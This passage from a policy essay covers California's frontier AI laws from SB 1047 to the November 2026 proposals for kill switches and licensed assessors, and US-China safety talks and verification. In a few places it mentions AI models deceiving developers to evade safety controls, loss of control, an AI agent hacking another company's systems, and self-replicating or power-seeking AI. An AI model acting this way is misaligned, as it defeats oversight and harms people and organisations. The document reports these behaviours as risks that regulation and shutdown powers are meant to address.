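Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). In an August 21 letter to Newsom signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that he was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign it.

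The exchange shows the value of stating interests, since Wiener could address Anthropic's concerns one at a time, while OpenAI's letter gave him no way to do so. But Anthropic had promised its support only if the whole list was met. Meeting half of it did not commit the company to support the bill, and Anthropic gave a lukewarm endorsement about a week before the legislature's final vote. A mediator would have asked Anthropic in July which requests it was willing to drop.

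In the August letter, Amodei also came close to saying what would change Anthropic's position on prescriptive rules. He thought they would make more sense once best practices existed, perhaps in two or three years, and gave aerospace as an example of an industry where they work. Anthropic's call for binding rules modelled on aviation in June 2026 was therefore consistent with a condition it had set out 22 months earlier.

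In 2024, Anthropic wanted liability to replace most pre-harm enforcement. Developers know their models better than officials do, so it expected them to choose better precautions if they had to pay for failures. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents $50 million of damage a year on average, so a developer that would have to pay for all the damage should buy it. A developer worth $2 billion can lose only that much, so the precaution saves it just $10 million a year on average, which is less than the precaution costs. Liability is therefore weakest against the largest disasters, which the bill was meant to address.

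### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used for critical decisions or in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading and worried about holding back innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

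Newsom's objection to regulating models by size was probably not decisive in his veto of SB 1047, because he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His worry about innovation fits that decision better, since SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have.

Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement on the California Senate's website.

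### The Joint Working Group

On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that leading academics would help the state develop workable safeguards. They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Newsom had given a leading role to Li, one of the bill's best-known critics. The group's job was to advise him, so it did not have to ask developers or campaigners whether they would accept the result.

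The group released a draft on March 18, 2025. The Governor of California's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) describes it as based on an empirical analysis of frontier models' capabilities and risks. The group invited public comments and published its final report on June 17. The comments seem to have changed the emphasis very little, since Pasadena Now's *Newsom's New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025) notes that the final version stressed whistleblowers and independent audits, as the draft had.

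*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the final report by 23 authors, drew on existing research and on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. Tobacco and oil companies, for example, knew more about the harm their products did than they told the public. The report also described an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators may write the wrong rules into law if they act early, but the harm may already have happened if they wait for proof.

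Their answer was to make developers produce the evidence. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* summarizes the main recommendations:

- Developers should disclose how they acquire training data, how they keep models safe and secure, what their tests found before release, and what effects their models have afterwards.
- They should report incidents to a government system like those in aviation and healthcare.
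- Independent researchers should be able to test models without fear that a company will ban them.
- Rules should apply according to a model's capabilities and effects as well as the computing power used to train it.

The group also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers. In 2024 the two sides had disagreed about whether officials could judge a developer's precautions when nobody knew what worked. The proposals by Bommasani and colleagues shifted the debate to what officials needed to know first. Like a conditional agreement, a law based on these proposals can suit people who disagree about the danger.

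### How the two bills compare

| | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and some modified versions | Over 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | All those with a covered model | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Follow a plan and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a plan and follow it |
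| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | None required |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down models under the developer's control | None required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees with certain safety responsibilities |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits before or after harm, with liability linked to the safety plan | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
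| What safety groups gave up | A new regulator and a stricter standard of care | Audits, shutdown and the link to liability |
| What developers gave up | Control over how officials judge their precautions | Secrecy about their safety plans and serious incidents |

Most of the details of SB 53 come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). SB 53's revenue threshold helps start-ups. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on a company with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million training a covered model. Under SB 53, the same company must publish a report on the model, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it doesn't have to publish a safety plan.

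SB 53 strongly resembles Anthropic's letter of July 2024. Developers decide what goes in their plans, the state punishes them for dishonesty, and they get the 15 days Anthropic had asked for. But SB 53 leaves out liability after a catastrophe, which the letter had called "the core of the proposal", so it asks less of developers on this point than Anthropic, one of the largest of them, had proposed. In August 2024, Amodei warned that transparency alone might let companies adopt very weak precautions, with only public disapproval to deter them.

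### Why the second bill succeeded

Wiener had already scaled down his 2024 plans by March 2025, when CalMatters reported that he praised the Working Group's draft report and hoped it would inform SB 53. At that stage the bill dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed this early version by 37 votes to 0. Wiener added the safety plans and incident reports in July, after the final report came out. The report therefore probably helped him expand the bill, but it did not persuade him to scale down his 2024 plans.

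The report also made the bill harder for Newsom to reject. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) cites the report in its findings, and according to a committee analysis (California State Assembly, 2025), the bill is intended to implement the report's recommendations. Newsom had demanded an evidence-based law, so vetoing one that followed his own experts would have been awkward. But Wiener followed their recommendations selectively, leaving out compulsory independent assessment and keeping a threshold based on computing power.

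The weaker content was probably necessary. The same analysis calls SB 53 "much narrower" than SB 1047 and its approach "very light-touch". Leading developers already published safety plans voluntarily, so the new duties added little to what they were doing, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Wiener made more concessions late in the process. A July version described by the California State Assembly (2025) protected contractors who reported risks, but the final law does not.

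National politics had changed as well. In 2024, opponents could tell Newsom to wait for federal action. By September 2025, President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and Newsom, who many expected to run for president, was presenting California as an alternative to Trump. The Verge's *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* quotes Scott Singer, one of the report's lead writers, as saying that federal discussions had "completely shifted" between the report's draft and final versions.

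A second veto in California would no longer have spared developers from similar rules elsewhere, so their fallback was worse than in 2024. Government Technology reported that Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws when the final report appeared, but the Senate rejected it two weeks later. New York's legislature had just passed a frontier AI bill, and most leading developers were about to sign the EU Code, which required similar plans.

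One state's experience cannot show how much each of these factors mattered. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, which suggests that other legislatures can pass this kind of law without first commissioning a report. However, they could copy California, which had no one to copy. Most plausibly, a transparency law could have passed in 2025 without the Working Group, but it would have contained less.

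### The first year of SB 53

The Act has applied since January 1, 2026. Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, but early that year the office had published only contact details, not the official reporting system, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The California Legislature exempted both kinds of document from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company reported its incidents, although they can read its safety plan.

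The hacking incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone is killed or injured, although some other events also count, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that campaigners wanted a lower threshold. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not meet the definition, even though the law was meant to produce evidence of this kind.

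*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a critical first step and says the state needs a stronger system for assessing models. It also lists choices that officials still have to make, including how detailed safety plans should be and which incident reports to examine first. Some of the study's contributors now work for the bodies it concerns: Cuéllar at Anthropic, one of the advisers at OpenAI, and another contributor at the state office that receives the incident reports.

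In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws to prepare for more independent assessment. SB 813 provides for certifying independent verification organisations, like those in the FRONTIER Act. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to hire an assessor, so the state will certify assessors before it has created much demand for them. The EU had the opposite problem, because its Code required assessments that few people were qualified to do.

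### The report of November 2026

On September 18, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) told officials to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027. It also gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days to study stricter rules, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. They had to consider:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers;
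- independent checks of the safety plans and risk reports that SB 53 requires;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular tests to show that it works;
- a wider definition of reportable incidents, to cover loss of control.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included audits and a kill switch. He called for evidence that year, and the 2026 attacks provided some, so he may have changed his mind. The attacks also alarmed the public, which made strict rules more attractive to him as a likely presidential candidate.

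The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in mid-November. The agency wrote it and consulted four experts, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), though news reports often credit it to a panel of experts. The four were Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the US AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield, a specialist in law and AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive.

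The report goes well beyond SB 1047. The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed assessors would check large developers throughout training, development and release. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) says the state, instead of the developer, might also choose the assessor for each evaluation. Rif Saurous of the testing organisation METR had told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, shorter than the deadline Anthropic opposed in 2024. Contractors would regain the whistleblower protection they lost in SB 53.

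California's proposal would let state officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would apply while a court reviewed it, and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Anthropic's draft federal bill would instead require a judge to agree before anyone could stop a model. California's approach is faster, but a mistaken order would harm the developer before a judge could correct it.

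The state could also limit the share of a company's computing power that AI systems use for AI research. With a limit of 20 percent, a company with 500,000 chips could use at most 100,000 this way. Companies would have to report each quarter how they divide their computing power. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, considers this the most important proposal, but warns that legislators will need a definition of AI research that companies cannot avoid by relabelling their work.

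The recommendations deal only with catastrophic risk, so they offer little to people mainly worried about discrimination, jobs or children's safety. The report's contributors argue that a system of qualified auditors would later make it easier to test for other harms. Cuéllar, now responding for Anthropic, said the company was encouraged by progress on issues such as independent evaluation.

None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to act quickly with the legislature, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the limit on AI research. Companies might challenge the new powers in court, arguing that the powers restrict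 free speech, reach beyond California's borders or deny developers due process.

An ordinary law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency law would take effect as soon as Becerra signed it, but would need two-thirds of both houses. Democrats have that many seats, but the strictest proposals could fail if even a few Democrats objected. A bill in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

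## Talks between the United States and China

California can make rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for a laboratory in Beijing. Rules that bind developers in both countries would need an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, and neither says much in public about what it would accept. An American official who said that Washington wanted a joint slowdown would invite attacks at home for being soft on China, and would also show the Chinese government how much Washington wanted a deal. A Chinese official who admitted to worrying about runaway AI might seem to be asking for a favour from the country in the lead. People without official posts can discuss these subjects more easily.

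### How unofficial talks work

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, and unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival states Track 2. In Track 1.5, officials take part as private individuals. Participants in Track 2 speak only for themselves. Under the Chatham House rule, they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They often begin with technical questions, which tend to have clearer answers than political ones. Afterwards they privately tell their own ministries, universities or companies what they learned.

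Suppose a Chinese professor says that Beijing would never admit foreign inspectors to its data centres but might declare how many AI chips it has. The professor risks little, because nobody can hold the Chinese government to the remark. An American participant can pass the idea to a contact in the White House, and if officials there dislike it, neither government has to refuse anything in public. However, the participants can't commit their governments to anything.

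Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) adapted these methods to AI in *International AI safety dialogues*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They meant them for meetings where mostly technical people, from at least the United States and China, would discuss catastrophes caused by AI that does not do what its designers intend.

Guest and colleagues base their advice on three kinds of evidence, all of which they describe as limited. The first is comparable past events, especially the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Historians credit Pugwash with contributing to two arms-control treaties, but few Chinese scientists took part. The 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, another such event, also involved few people from rival states. The other two kinds of evidence are handbooks on Track II,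 which mostly concern violent conflicts, and the researchers' own knowledge of AI governance. Nobody had yet tested the resulting advice on AI.

They recommend that organisers treat a dialogue as a joint search for the truth, not a negotiation. Facilitators should point out when participants misunderstand each other. In one deadlock, each side thought its own politics was messy and the other's was orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The talks resumed once the facilitator pointed this out. Organisers should also choose neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and provide a glossary, because some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese.

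Participants should know how little influence the others may have, or they will feel betrayed when another participant's employer does the opposite of what that participant said. Guest and colleagues expect people from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than the American participants have to theirs, which makes them better messengers but may limit what they can say.

A forum for talks can easily lose its reputation for neutrality. The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism. President Johnson's administration then avoided the conferences for fear of political attacks. Inviting people from other countries makes a meeting look less like a contest between the United States and China, but it may also make the guest list seem biased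 against China, because most countries with many AI experts are American allies.

Guest and colleagues also warn that researchers might reveal how to build stronger models. This could speed up development, give dangerous knowledge to more people, and make employers unwilling to let their staff attend. They suggest banning such technical details, though they think the extra risk is small because researchers who want to share these ideas can already publish them. A subtler danger is that arguments about how much harm AI could do also suggest how powerful it could be, which might make participants want to build it faster. Guest and colleagues therefore advise against spending much time on military uses.

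### Five meetings of scientists

The best-known unofficial talks on catastrophic risk are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names four founders: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The research organisation FAR.AI ran the first meeting and describes it in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum now organises the series. Fynn Heide, one of the three people who wrote the 2023 guidance, leads the forum.

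| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023 | A joint strategy against AI risks |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | Safety as a global public good, with proof and verification |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI that does not follow human intentions |
| London | 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

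AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024) summarizes the Beijing statement, which called for national rules and international cooperation to enforce the red lines. The red lines ruled out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Silicon UK quotes the statement's comparison with the Cold War: "Humanity again needs to co-ordinate to avert a catastrophe".

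Red lines are of little use unless someone can tell when a developer is about to cross them. In Venice, the scientists discussed early warning thresholds, signs that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability, according to Tsinghua University. Under their statement, developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross the red lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. States could enforce common standards by denying market access to those who break them. The scientists also asked for research into independent ways to verify safety claims, according to AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024).

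The London statement has a narrower focus. It warns that, within a year, people with little technical skill could carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. It calls on governments to recognize this as a common threat, protect critical infrastructure and strengthen the safeguards on frontier models. It lists loss of control only among longer-term challenges. The two governments can accept this agenda more easily than a ban on self-improving AI, because neither wants a criminal gang to have such abilities, while a ban would restrict their own companies.

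The statements show that leading Chinese and Western scientists can agree on quite specific demands. They are weaker evidence of whether experts in general agree, because people who attend a meeting on extreme risks are likely to be worried already. Unlike Rosenberg and colleagues' project, the dialogues brought together Chinese and Western scientists, but they probably did little to reconcile sceptics with people who fear catastrophe.

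### Did the scientists influence governments?

There is little evidence that these meetings changed official policy. On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and the enthusiasm might have been only politeness. Two months later, Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and Western safety researchers, cited the meeting at the official AI summit in Seoul. This brought the idea to the governments there, but it does not show that any of them adopted it.

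A more promising case is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutes that appeared in February 2025. Five months earlier, Yao, one of its senior backers, had signed the Venice statement, which asked states to support AI safety institutes. He may have brought the idea back from Venice, but China could also have followed the several Western countries that already had such institutes.

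The route from scientists to American officials seems weaker. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that officials, including those at the testing office CAISI, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings both attended.

Fear of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model may have done more than any statement to restart official talks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, date the turning point to Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of the software flaws the model had found. This announcement could also explain why the governments and the London scientists both turned their attention to misuse by criminals and terrorists at about the same time.

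### The official channel in 2026

American and Chinese officials had previously met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would draw up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", and China's foreign ministry confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue. During trade talks in September, the two teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

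When the presidents met at the White House later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and to hold a continuing dialogue. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It also said that both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but official Chinese accounts still use "AI".

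The difference in names is probably harmless, since Trump uses his term for AI in general. Differences over what other words mean could cause more trouble. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing before the September summit, notes that Xi wants AI to be "secure and controllable". To an American safety researcher, the phrase suggests a model that obeys its users, but in Chinese policy it can also mean technology that is safe from foreign interference.

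The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, while Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) describes that meeting as the "next exchange". On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

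Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced this agreement on television the next day. It would extend the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to all military decisions that use AI. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a broader and vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Without a shared text, it is hard to tell what either side accepted.

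It is also unclear whether the dialogue itself had held a formal session by December. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the summit that the details of the incident channel were still to come. Trade officials moved faster, holding the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which also came out of the May summit, by video on November 13, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

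A channel can also fail when a government most needs it. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Silence on an AI channel would also be ambiguous, since it could mean either that nothing had gone wrong or that someone was hiding a problem.

### Experts without authority, officials without expertise

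Asia Society argues that mistrust is only part of the problem. Both countries also have what it calls an expertise-authority gap, in which the people who can test a frontier model have little power and those in power cannot do the testing.

| Institution | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | The most experience of testing frontier models in the US government | Power over their release |
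| Treasury (US) | Access to Trump and leadership of the talks | Staff and experience in AI |
| National Security Agency (US) | Classified cyber expertise and influence | An easy role in diplomacy, because it is a spy agency |
| CnAISDA (China) | Institutes that study and test models | Government authority, or tests of its own |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Power to clear AI services for release | A special remit for frontier risks |
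| Foreign ministry (China) | Responsibility for international talks | Technical staff and power over other ministries |

The gap can make a sincere political promise useless. If the presidents agree to warn each other about models that could help make a biological weapon, someone has to define the danger, test for it, and make a company cooperate when the test is positive. If three institutions hold those powers and none can instruct the others, the warning may never be sent.

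Accounts of the Geneva meeting differ on who had technical expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, so the discussion drifted into trade disputes. Asia Society describes the leaders of both teams as generalists. The disagreement may partly reflect different standards for expertise, because the two Americans in charge worked on technology policy and were more technical than Chinese diplomats, but they were not model testers.

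MacCarthy and Schonander propose sending senior officials and qualified experts to the talks together. Asia Society thinks the Chinese signatories of the IDAIS statements can help connect the two systems, since they know their Western counterparts and have influence at home. Kimmel suggests that the US government also seek public comments, as it did on the Board of Trade, and ask companies and researchers which safety efforts would fail without the Chinese government's involvement.

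### Share information first, or agree limits first?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to start as a regular exchange between technical agencies. Each side would explain how it tests for cyber, biological and nuclear dangers and what it does about them, without having to make concessions. The talks would leave out chip exports, China's open models and Chinese access to American models, and would cover red lines only once trust had grown.

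This design serves both governments' existing interest in avoiding accidents and attacks by third parties, and it gives them something useful even if they never sign an agreement. Other experts think such exchanges are realistic. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student study at the Geneva Graduate Institute by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, found that experts considered incident reporting and a shared classification of risks among the most feasible forms of cooperation.

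Kimmel asked seven former American officials experienced in talks with China, and six people from Track II or AI safety work, to rate twelve topics. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of AI to repair open-source software better than even odds of progress, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. The thirteen respondents were Kimmel's contacts and people they referred, so they cannot represent either profession, and no serving Chinese official took part. Still, the result suggests that scientists should not assume governments can achieve what scientists agree on. It also complicates the advice to avoid military topics, since nuclear risk was one of the few the former officials thought feasible.

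The main argument against starting with information is that it commits nobody to anything. Kimmel concedes that both governments might want to talk and do nothing, perhaps to appear responsible or to delay binding rules. This approach might also be too slow. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years, while Amodei warned in September of a possible catastrophe within six to twelve months.

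Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants the talks to aim for agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such constraints would address the concern of people who think the race itself is the danger. Sharing test methods would not, because it does not slow anyone down.

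China has reason to suspect an offer that both countries cut their computing power by the same proportion. Even if Washington considers the cuts equal, Beijing may see them as a commitment to stay behind. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. If both cut their computing power by a fifth, they would have 60 and 12 percent of the current total, and the United States would still have five times as much as China. If both instead accepted a ceiling of 15 percent of the current total, the United States would have to give up four fifths of its computing power.

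McGuire also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, though he would handle them separately from the safety talks. Separating them stops a dispute over chips from ending the talks, but it also rules out the obvious trade, in which China accepts limits in return for better chips. The separation may also be hard to maintain, because the AI dialogue grew out of trade negotiations and Washington announced new restrictions on technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

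Each government has an alternative to a bilateral deal. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to set up the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, and 24 parties have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. Both give their sponsors allies and influence, but neither can protect its sponsor from an accident in the other country's laboratories.

### Why verification is the crux

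Asking China whether it would pause cannot settle American doubts unless someone can check the answer. A government that meant to slow down would say yes, but so would one that meant to continue in secret while its rival stopped.

Suppose a government gains 50 points if both sides slow down, loses 100 if it slows down alone, and neither gains nor loses if it refuses. Its rival offers a mutual slowdown, and the government thinks there is an even chance that the rival is sincere. Sincere and insincere rivals would both make this offer, so hearing it does not change those odds. Accepting is therefore worth half of 50 minus half of 100, an expected loss of 25 points.

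Now suppose inspectors correctly clear 90 percent of sincere rivals but wrongly clear 20 percent of cheats. Out of 100 rivals, half of them sincere, they would clear 45 sincere ones and 10 cheats. A rival that passes therefore has an 82 percent chance of being sincere (45 out of 55), and accepting would gain about 23 points on average. Even these imperfect inspections make accepting worthwhile when it would otherwise be a bad bet. A sincere government should want inspectors because they can provide evidence of its sincerity that its own statements cannot.

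Inspectors also have to find a breach quickly. If both countries stop when the United States leads by nine months, four months of secret Chinese work would cut that lead to five months, and four months of secret American work would extend it to thirteen. China would have no lead to protect it from a breach, so it has at least as much reason as the United States to demand fast inspections, although American politicians usually worry about Chinese cheating.

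Computing power is the easiest thing to check. Guest and colleagues explain that advanced training needs many specialised chips, usually close together, so governments could keep a register of who owns them and look for unexplained training runs. Developers often rent their chips, so the owners would also have to report who rents them. But counting chips would not show what a model can do, or whether a company was using AI to improve its methods without adding chips.

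Inspecting the models themselves creates a dilemma because it requires much the same access as spying. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and Asia Society warns that people in Washington can easily interpret this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. Amodei refused when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos. Kimmel expects China to be just as reluctant to open its own systems. He compares the AI race to China's nuclear build-up, in which China appears to be trying to catch up before it discusses limits.

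Researchers could make this easier by finding ways to prove compliance without exposing the model. Scientists from both countries could work on these methods together long before their governments agree to a limit, and the Venice statement already asks for such research. Joint work would also help because both governments would need to trust the method.

Better verification would change a government's position only if that government wants a deal but fears cheating. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, so he might reject even a limit that inspectors could verify perfectly. Beijing might also reject such a limit if it kept China in second place.
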